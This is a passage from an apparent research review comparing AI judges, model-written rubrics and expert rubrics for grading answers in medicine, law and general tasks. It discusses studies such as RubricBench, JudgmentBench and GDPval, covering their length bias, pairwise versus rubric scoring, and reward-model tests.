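In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues at University College London (2026) tested whether a judge detects a single clinical error. They took 254 English conversations from HealthBench, each with a good reference answer. GPT-4.1 then made a copy of each answer with one harmful change, such as leaving out a warning sign, removing a reason not to take a drug or adding unfounded reassurance, and kept the rest of the text the same. GPT-4.1 was also the judge.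 It compared the two versions six times, three times in each order, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

The judge used no rubric, a generic rubric of six qualities, a rubric that GPT-4o wrote from the user's question, or a rubric from the researchers' own system. That system searches medical sources such as public health agencies and PubMed, breaks what it finds into separate facts, works out what the user needs, and then drafts and checks a rubric.

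| Rubric | Original wins | Tie | Altered copy wins | Physicians' criteria covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% | |
| Generic | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o's | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 40.8% |
| Retrieval-based | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 50.2% |

Without a rubric, the judge rarely preferred the altered copy, but it called most pairs a tie. Rubrics helped by turning ties into correct choices. Even with the best rubric, the judge missed the error in 62% of the pairs.

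The last column shows how many of the physicians' HealthBench criteria each rubric covered. This coverage was surprisingly weakly related to how many errors the judge caught. GPT-4o's rubrics covered ten times as many criteria as the generic rubric, but raised the win rate by only 2.6 percentage points, or about seven pairs, which could easily be chance. The generic rubric probably did well because it suited the test. Two of its six qualities cover missing warning signs, unsafe drugs and overconfident reassurance, which are much like the errors GPT-4.1 had inserted.

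Chen and colleagues also emphasise that the average gap between the scores of the two versions was 8.7 points with their rubrics, compared with 1.9 with the generic rubric. But the gaps are about the same as a share of the points available, because the generic rubric has 13 points in total, while the positive criteria in their one full example add up to 69.

The experiment has no arm with the physicians' own rubrics, so it can't show whether an expert rubric would have been better, or by how much. When Farrow and colleagues planted clinical errors in other answers, scores on physicians' rubrics often stayed the same.

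Using GPT-4.1 both to make the errors and to judge them limits the test further. The test includes only errors that GPT-4.1 could introduce deliberately, so it doesn't measure how well the judge detects mistakes that GPT-4.1 would make itself. GPT-4.1 may also have made some changes so slight that a tie was a reasonable verdict.

The coverage figures depend heavily on which model decides whether a generated rubric covers a physician's criterion. The retrieval-based rubrics' coverage was 50.2% when GPT-4.1 decided, but 41% and 43% when two other models did. The generic rubric's coverage ranged from 4% to 29% across the three models. On a Chinese medical benchmark, the best coverage was 31.9%. Conversely, only 29% of the retrieval-based criteria had a counterpart in the physicians' rubrics. Some of this mismatch may be harmless, since two physicians writing rubrics for the same conversation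 would also choose different criteria.

The researchers did use the physicians' rubrics in a separate experiment, in which a small model revised its answers after receiving criticism. The answers' score on the physicians' criteria rose from 59% to 64% when the criticism used no rubric, 66% when it used GPT-4o's rubrics, 68% with the retrieval-based rubrics and 74% with the physicians'. The physicians' rubrics had an unfair advantage because they were also used to mark the answers. The fairer comparison is between 64% and 68%, which suggests that a good generated rubric gives a model some useful guidance it wouldn't have produced unprompted.

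*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared physicians' criteria at different levels of detail. Several models from the Qwen family judged pairs of HealthBench answers, one by a physician and one deliberately poor. The models did best with criteria specific to the conversation. Criteria shared by many conversations also worked better than no rubric, but broader criteria produced many ties because both answers met them.

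The way the poor answers were written makes this result less impressive. A model wrote each one to satisfy rubrics from other, randomly chosen conversations, so the answer probably covered the wrong points, which would be easy to detect with the right conversation's rubric. Telling apart two serious attempts at the same question would be a harder test.

### Human and model-written rubrics on the same pairs

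The clearest comparison of human rubrics with a judge's own comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers general tasks. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. About a quarter of the tasks are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the rest include chat, coding and safety. Seven models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with a human one. The table shows how often the models chose the same answer as people.

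| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

On average, a judge's own rubric raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, and a human rubric raised it to 83%.

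Judges scored low without a rubric partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for pairs in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, and they found some of the pairs by using AI judges to identify where the judges' reasoning went wrong. Judges would do much better on ordinary pairs. The selection is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two kinds of rubric, although a model that reasons badly about a task may also write bad criteria for it.

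For the human rubrics, annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, before seeing either answer. Two people worked independently and a senior reviewer merged their lists, so these rubrics took more work than a model's single attempt.

More computing, in the form of 32 generated rubrics instead of 4, didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues tried their more elaborate method, which tests draft criteria on sample answers, on the same pairs. It chose the right answer only 59.8% of the time, even after they excluded pairs with nearly equal scores.

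The pattern also held for the STEM tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 56.0% of them without a rubric, 55.6% with its own and 89.2% with a human-written one. These are mostly reasoning problems, so the result may not carry over to judging a research proposal.

The generated rubrics contained many criteria but often missed the important ones. Five methods of writing them recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they added matched nothing in the human rubrics. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks the user. A medical judge using a rubric with the same flaw might reward a precise dose for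 a child whose weight was not given.

The judges were still wrong about one time in six when they had human rubrics. Some of these errors came from judges that ignored the rubric. One judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. Benchmarks such as *PRBench* avoid this kind of override by having the judge rule on each criterion and a program add up the weights.

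### Marked answers and issue trees in law

*GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis et al., 2025) used Greek bar exam questions to test how much an AI judge's grading improves when it is told which parts of a correct answer matter. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate has to say who is liable. According to the reference answer, the assistant is liable for negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as the employer under Article 922.

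The plain judge received the facts, the question, the model answer and an AI system's answer. It scored the AI answer from 1 to 10 for its use of the facts, its citations and its analysis. The other version of the judge also received the passages that lawyers had marked in the model answer for each of the three scores, and the crucial words in each passage. Both versions therefore had the correct law, but only the second had information about what the lawyers considered essential.

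Two lawyers graded the answers of five AI systems in each exam session, covering 87 questions in all. The researchers then calculated soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the lawyers and the judge rank one system above another. For each pair of systems, they calculated the probability that a lead as large as the observed one would arise by chance, once from the lawyers' scores ($p^h$) and once from the judge's ($p^m$). The pair then counts as

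$$1 - |p^h - p^m|$$

If the lawyers' scores give a probability of 0.02 and the judge's give 0.30, the pair counts as 0.72. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

| Judge | Model answer only | With marked passages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 | +0.133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 | +0.048 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 | +0.043 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 | +0.013 |
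| Llama-Krikri-8B | 0.747 | 0.751 | +0.004 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.819 | 0.749 | −0.070 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 | −0.170 |

With the marked passages, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 matched the lawyers about as well as the lawyers matched each other (0.85). This comparison slightly favours the models, because the researchers compared the models with the two lawyers' combined scores.

The average over all seven judges is 0.73 with or without the marked passages, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the passages improve judging. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4.1-nano did worse with them, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions. Five systems give only ten pairs to compare, so even fairly large changes could be noise. The safest conclusion is that a capable judge with a correct model answer already ranks systems much as lawyers do, and that adding the lawyers' priorities to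 its instructions probably helps a little.

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, took their criteria from Korean court judgments. They used Gemini-2.0-Flash to turn each judgment into a rubric, a tree of legal issues with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each, and corrected errors in the 300 test cases by hand. In one case, a family claims on a dead man's insurance. Whether the insurer must pay depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was external, such as choking, or an existing illness. An AI answer earns credit for raising each issue and more for reaching the court's conclusion.

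Two groups of lawyers used the trees to grade answers to 44 cases and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for the commercial models from OpenAI and Google, 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B, and only 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma. A detailed rubric evidently doesn't make up for a weak judge. The figures may overstate agreement on the subtler issues, because half of the points depend on whether the answer predicts the court's final order, which is easy to check.

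Lee and colleagues then replaced the tree with a single score from 0 to 10. The judges still had the full text of the court's judgment, and the prompt described what scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10 mean. Every pair of AI judges agreed less when using this broad scale than when using the tree, so listing the issues made the judges more consistent with one another. The comparison covers only agreement among AI judges, so it can't show whether the tree also brought them closer to the lawyers.

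### Model-written rubrics compared with experts' rubrics

A mismatch between a model's rubric and an expert's is hard to interpret unless we know how closely two experts' rubrics match. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison for Hyperscribe, a system that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. An AI scoring agent used each rubric to rank ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The table shows the median Kendall's tau between the rankings.

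| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, a second clinician's rubric was clearly a better substitute than o3's. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.55 means the two rubrics put 78% of pairs of notes in the same order, while 0.39 means 70%. For the last three, o3's rubric did as well or slightly better.

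Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to a ceiling effect. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, so there were fewer differences for the clinicians' rubrics to agree on. They also credit an improvement in the model's rubrics, but that can't be right, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the same 823 rubrics were used to score every version of the notes.

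The clinicians' rubrics may have been partly out of date by then. Clinicians wrote them after comparing several Hyperscribe notes for the same case, so the rubrics may have targeted faults that later versions no longer had. Results for the first four versions are probably the better guide to how well o3 can replace a clinician.

The task also favoured o3. The rubrics had to assess only whether a note recorded the consultation faithfully, so o3 needed to know what was in the transcript, which it had, but not whether the treatment was right. Every rubric also had to include a criterion for completeness and another for not repeating the existing chart, which must have increased agreement between them. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

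The clinicians, too, had trouble turning their judgments of notes into usable rubrics. A clinician first picked the best and worst of three to five notes, and the rubric then had to score the best above the worst in all three repeated runs. Of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, although some of the others may have been early drafts. An accepted rubric cost about $29.50 in clinicians' time, compared with 2 cents for one of o3's, which didn't have to pass this test.

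Tkachenko and colleagues used harder material to compare experts' rubrics with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote using the team's method. Another model ranked eight answers to each task with each kind of rubric. The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.39 on HealthBench, 0.52 on the law and finance tasks in *PRBench* and 0.42 on 28 ProfBench tasks in physics, finance and consulting. Spearman correlations usually come out higher than Kendall's tau for the same rankings, so o3's match with the clinicians was probably at least as close.

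The result for law and finance also depended on experts, because GPT-5.1 received their step-by-step reasoning for each *PRBench* task before it wrote the rubric. Such material can make a large difference. A different rubric generator improved from 0.23 to 0.35 on those tasks when it received the experts' reasoning and some sample answers.

The correlation on an individual task can swing much more than the average. In one HealthBench conversation, about a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe, the first draft of the rubric correlated at 0.61 with the physicians' rubric. Adding four criteria lowered this to 0.42, and removing superficial criteria then raised it to 0.93. With only eight answers to rank, a few criteria can change most of the order.

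When a judge disagrees with an expert rubric, the rubric may be at fault. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because they found vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. They also noticed that the physician-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the physicians' own rubrics. Either those answers leave out information physicians want, or the rubrics require more than a physician would normally say.

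Showing a model expert rubrics may help it write others. Dhole and Agichtein found that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote poor rubrics without help but did better after seeing physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar conversations. Some of the gain may come from copying, since many HealthBench conversations share criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement when they showed GPT-5.1 expert rubrics for other tasks in the same dataset. Their examples may have been less relevant, or GPT-5.1 may have had less to learn from them.

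In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write generic rubrics, with one list of qualities for each type of task. For summaries of biomedical papers, between 60% and 100% of GPT-4o's distinct criteria, depending on the prompt, matched criteria that people had chosen. But when different models applied GPT-4o's list, their scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.16 for accuracy and 0.00 for use of terminology. For everyday dialogue, the correlations for GPT-4o's list ranged from 0.40 to 0.78.

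When the models applied generic criteria written by people, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue but only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. The models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Still, the contrast suggests that choosing "accuracy" as a criterion is easier than knowing what is accurate.

### Rewording a rubric without expert labels

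If AI judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and a model could try to fix it without expert help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea. Five judges scored a sample of answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. The researchers then compared the judges' new scores with one another and with human ratings not used in the rewriting.

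On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, didn't detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random. This barely affected agreement among the judges, so the method had found the criteria that were causing disagreement.

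Making a criterion clearer can lead judges to agree on the wrong reading. Suppose a medical criterion requires an answer to tell the patient to see a doctor "soon", and a model rewrites this as "within a week". The judges will now agree almost perfectly, but if the physician who wrote the criterion meant "within a day", the judges will pass dangerous answers.

On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't detectably improve either kind of agreement. Macro F1 with the physicians fell by 0.023, which could be chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The test was limited because the procedure changed only 5 of the 34 criteria and found no suitable examples to attach to them. The format of the request had a larger effect. Macro F1 was 0.06 lower with HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, than when the judges gave only a verdict.

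Rewording a rubric without checking the result can make a judge less accurate. Sharma and colleagues, in their study of research reports, found that letting a model expand the criteria lowered macro F1 by about 20 points. Han and Kim also cite Bagaria and colleagues (2026), who found that a rubric's wording can itself drive a judge's scores. When that happens, part of the score depends on how the criterion is worded rather than on the answer being judged.

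Deleting unclear criteria may work better than rewriting them. CalibratedRubric, another 2026 method that Han and Kim describe, drops criteria on which judges disagree, and it increased agreement with human labels. But it may also drop criteria that are important but hard to judge.

### Facts, priorities and thresholds

A domain rubric can give a judge the facts, the priorities in the case at hand, and the standard an answer has to meet. A stronger general model can replace some of these much more easily than others.

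Facts are the easiest part of a domain rubric to replace. GPT-4.1 had enough medical knowledge to plant the errors in the London experiment, yet it called 79% of the pairs a tie when it judged them without a rubric. It probably missed the errors mainly because it didn't look for them rather than because it lacked medical knowledge. Stronger models have more knowledge, and a model with access to medical or legal sources can look up much of what it lacks. Facts from experts remain most valuable where sources are hard to find, or where the judge is confidently wrong and so has no reason to check a source.

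Deciding what matters most is harder for models. When Chen and colleagues removed the step in their system that identifies needs the user hasn't mentioned, coverage of the physicians' criteria fell by 14.6 percentage points. Removing the step that breaks the medical evidence into separate facts lowered coverage by only 0.4 points, although other steps could still use that evidence. In *RubricBench*, GPT-4o-mini scored 27 points higher as a judge with human criteria than with its own, and the much stronger Gemini-3-Pro scored 22 points higher. That is a small improvement for such a large difference in ability, though models released since then may have narrowed the gap further. Models seem to come closest to experts when the material determines what matters, as a transcript largely does for a clinical note.

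The threshold is partly a choice, so more knowledge can't fully determine it. The AI judge that Lee and colleagues examined used the same issue trees as the lawyers but was more lenient, accepting legal concepts that only resembled the right one. On the safety tasks in *RubricBench*, DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with people 34% of the time without a rubric, 31% with a rubric it wrote itself and 95% with one written by humans. The human rubrics specified when an answer should be a refusal. A model can't work out from medical knowledge alone how cautious a particular hospital wants its advice to be, although it can follow the hospital's instructions.

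Even an expert rubric only partly sets the threshold for a good enough answer, because words such as "clearly explains" can be read strictly or leniently. Graded examples can reduce this ambiguity, which may be why a small medical judge's grades in *ClinConsensus* came closer to physicians' grades after it was trained on the grading task. A model could draft most of a rubric and look up its facts, but experts would still have to decide what counts as good enough and grade some answers as examples.

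## Scoring against a rubric compared with choosing between two answers

AI judges usually match experts better when they have an expert's rubric, but rubric scoring may not be the best way to use experts. The main evidence against it comes from a study in law, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising lawyers graded AI answers with expert-written rubrics on some tasks and picked the better of two answers on others. They came much closer to the intended ranking when they picked between two answers.

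### The JudgmentBench experiment

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled to represent work at large commercial firms. One task is to make an indemnification clause more favourable to the client, and another is to write questions for a first client interview. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria, including deductions for faults such as invented facts.

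To compare the two methods fairly, Yang and colleagues needed a ranking that neither method had produced. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers in which six qualities, such as precision, completeness and nuance, were all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no rubric and no option to declare a tie. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task.

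| | Choosing between answers | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it a higher score, with tied scores counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

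### Why the win rates are the better guide

The rank correlations exaggerate the difference between the two methods. Three levels can be ordered in only six ways, so without ties Spearman's correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5, even if their average scores differ by only a fraction of a point.

Yang and colleagues also pooled all the judgments on a task before calculating its correlation, and pooling magnifies small advantages. They had an average of 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of preferring the higher level, and their errors are independent, the majority will prefer it 93% of the time. With a 54% chance each, the majority will prefer it 64% of the time, so a gap of 13 percentage points becomes one of 29. Averaging rubric scores has a similar effect.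 The pooled choices put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 29 of the 30 tasks, while the average rubric scores did so on 17.

The pooled result is relevant to a benchmark that can use many lawyers per task. The win rate is a better guide to how reliable one lawyer's judgment is, and a single choice isn't very reliable. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers.

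Having more lawyers score the answers can't fix a rubric that measures something other than what was intended. Yang and colleagues point out that the average of many rubric scores converges on whatever the rubric rewards, so it may not rank the answers in the intended order.

The time saving also depends on the number of answers. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring six answers would take a little under half an hour, and so would comparing every pair of them. With more than six answers, comparing every pair would take longer than scoring. An evaluator can skip some pairs, but the results will be somewhat less precise.

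### AI graders and negative points

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight AI graders. All eight came closer to the intended order when they chose between answers than when they scored with the rubric. The table shows the win rates for five of them.

| Grader | Choosing between answers | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
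| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Claude Opus 4.8's high win rate doesn't show that it judges legal work better than lawyers do. The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a program that always picked the answer with more words would have a win rate of 0.993. Claude judges may also recognise how a Claude model writes when told to be excellent.

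GPT-5.4's ordering of the three levels matched the lawyers' only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.200 for rubric scores and 0.375 for choices. The lawyers' pooled choices nearly always followed the intended order, so the 0.375 mostly reflects GPT-5.4's difficulty in recovering that order. GPT-5.4-mini's choices matched the lawyers' better, at 0.611. But they were also the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count and number of headings, so the match may be closer only because GPT-5.4-mini, like the lawyers, favors long answers.

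Negative points explain much of GPT-5.4's trouble with the rubrics. On average, it gave "excellent" answers more positive points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 compared with 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 compared with 1.9), so the total fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. It counted every occurrence of a fault, and longer answers have more room for faults.

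These deductions may have been correct. If the "excellent" answers really contained more invented or irrelevant material, they deserved to lose points and the intended order was wrong. For the lawyers, removing the deductions made little difference (from 57% of tasks to 63%), so negative points can't explain why their rubric scores performed so badly.

### Length, constructed quality and tied criteria

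Length is the most serious problem for the result. Yang and colleagues took 300 pairs that twelve of the lawyers had already judged, replaced the weaker answer in each with one longer than the "excellent" answer, and had the same lawyers judge the pairs again. If the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the "intermediate" one had 1,000, for example, the replacement had about 3,000. The win rate for "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

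Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the "excellent" answer as much as being shorter now hurt it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. With answers of equal length, the win rate would be about 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 63%. That is close to the rubrics' 54%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lawyers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

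Yang and colleagues reply that length can be part of quality, since a careful legal answer covers exceptions and edge cases. The new 3,000-word answer may also have been better than the 1,000-word one it replaced, in which case the calculation counts a real improvement as an effect of length. They also found no sign that a larger difference in length made the lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer. But the lawyers could have favored the longer answer regardless of how much longer it was. The lawyers probably didn't read everything, since they took about two minutes per comparison and the longer answer was typically about 600 words longer than the shorter one.

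The intended order is also open to doubt because it comes from instructions to one model. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that the instructions moved all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics are good at detecting. To address this kind of concern, Yang and colleagues generated answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Its win rate was 0.58 when choosing between two answers and 0.45 when scoring against a rubric, much the same gap as before. No lawyers judged these mixed answers.

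A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had judged the differences between the levels realistic. But among the seven participants with at least 20 years' experience, the win rate was only 0.557 for choices between two answers and 0.506 for rubric scores. Senior lawyers may not value what the instructions produced, though seven people are too few to be sure.

The rubrics mostly didn't distinguish between levels. When Yang and colleagues compared "excellent" and "intermediate" answers on single criteria that award points, the two received the same points 75% of the time. The "excellent" answer received more in 14% of comparisons and fewer in 11%. One task is to identify the form a company must file for a contested proxy statement, and its rubric has just two criteria. Three answers that all name the right form may deserve the same score even if one explains the rule better.

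Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% concerned one of the six intended qualities, mainly completeness. So the rubrics were relevant, but they may not have covered judgment and nuance well. The researchers accept that other rubrics might have done better, and Nagl notes that nobody had validated these against graded answers.

The two methods also differed in whose standards the lawyers applied. Lawyers who chose between answers relied on their own, while those who gave scores had to follow someone else's. No group compared answers using the rubric or scored them without it, so the advantage could come from the pairwise format or from the freedom to use expert judgment.

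Nagl describes an experiment by Cope and colleagues that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the format. GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four US law-school exams, and its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. When GPT-5 had the rubric, comparing scripts in pairs worked no better than scoring them. Using the professors' grades as the standard naturally favours their rubrics. Still, these were real scripts of varying quality, and the rubric mattered more than the format.

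### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise judging for professional work in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals compared AI work with a human expert's work on the same task, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choices.

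They score a preference for the AI's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two graders with scores $H$ and $A$ is the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

so a tie counts as half agreement with either preference. The automated grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The gap of 5 points sounds small, but a grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from there, the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the professionals' agreement.

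The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which may reflect a preference for output from its own model family. Its figures also exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks, which it often couldn't grade or was likely to grade badly, for example because they required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for professionals. Their results don't directly show whether rubrics are better, because nobody graded the same work against a rubric.

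### Physicians and scientists choosing between answers

In the largest recent test in medicine, general judges were poor substitutes for physicians even when choosing between two answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, collected 1,156 comparisons from 149 US physicians, each judging questions in their own specialty. The physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. They preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities they judged, including accuracy and clinical usefulness.

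The three general models then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the other three. Averaged over the five qualities, Kendall's tau between the judge's and the physicians' rankings of the four systems was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the judges into a jury gave −0.067. Ranking the best system first and the other three at random would give 0.5 on average.

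Some of this disagreement is unimportant, because physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy, but they clearly placed GPT-5.5 last. Answer length may also have contributed to that ranking, since GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer.

OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. Feng and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which general models instead outscored OpenEvidence. In that study, 12 physicians scored answers one at a time on standardised rubrics. The scoring method might explain the reversal, but the questions and physicians also differed.

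When experts choose between two answers, they don't always choose based on content. *MedArena* (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians, who mentioned depth, detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy when they explained their choices. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests that headings and section titles partly sway experts who compare the content of scientific surveys.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, show why a rubric can disagree with experts' preferences and still measure what it was meant to measure. They studied a benchmark that scores AI reports on computer science questions partly by how much of a model-written rubric each report covers. On 20 questions, these coverage scores agreed with experts' overall preferences for only 25% of pairs. When the same experts rated how well each report covered what they expected, agreement rose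 to 58%. The rubric measured coverage moderately well, but the experts' preferences depended largely on other things. The rubrics in *JudgmentBench* may also have measured what they were meant to measure, while experts' preferences depended largely on other things.

### Ranking, diagnosis and pass marks

Choosing between two answers is best used to rank systems. It can separate answers that all meet the same criteria, and Anand's tests on general chat suggest that one AI judge can rank systems very consistently this way. The evaluator needs to show the judge each pair in both orders and check whether the ranking holds when the answers are similar in length. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) found that pairwise AI judgments of scientific surveys matched citation rankings better than absolute scores did, but the correlation was only 0.41 and citations are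 a rough measure of quality.

A single preference between two answers is much less informative than a ranking of systems. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs when ties counted as a separate verdict. The benchmark's scores also matched experts' preferences better for whole systems than for individual reports.

To fix a system's faults, a developer needs to know what was wrong with an answer. A rubric shows which criterion the answer failed, but a single preference doesn't. Asking for several preferences about each pair gives some of this detail. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts who compare two literature reviews vote on four separate aspects, such as coverage of the literature, as well as on which review is better overall. These votes can show that a system's reviews tend to miss relevant papers, but not which papers are missing.

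A pass mark needs an absolute standard. Choosing between two answers doesn't provide one, because the better answer wins even if both are dangerous. Examiners who use comparative judgment address this by including work of a known standard in the comparisons, and *LitReview Arena* lets experts mark both reviews as bad. A rubric produces an absolute score, but someone still has to check that the score is valid. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, an AI judge graded three AI-written judgments using an exam committee's criteria and legal analysis, and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

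A rubric with a pass mark therefore probably needs to list the errors that fail an answer whatever else it gets right. An evaluator could use such a rubric to reject unacceptable answers and then compare the rest in pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest another combination, in which the rubric guides the comparison instead of producing a score.

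## Reward models in specialized fields and training with rubrics

Errors in the scores from judges and reward models matter more in training than in evaluation, because a model trained on the scores learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the judge or the rubric overrates. Some researchers therefore test whether a reward model prefers the better answer, and others train a model on the scores and check whether its answers improve.

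### Preference tests in law

Two teams published legal benchmarks called LegalRewardBench within about a month of each other in 2026. The later one, *LEGALREWARDBENCH* by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment.

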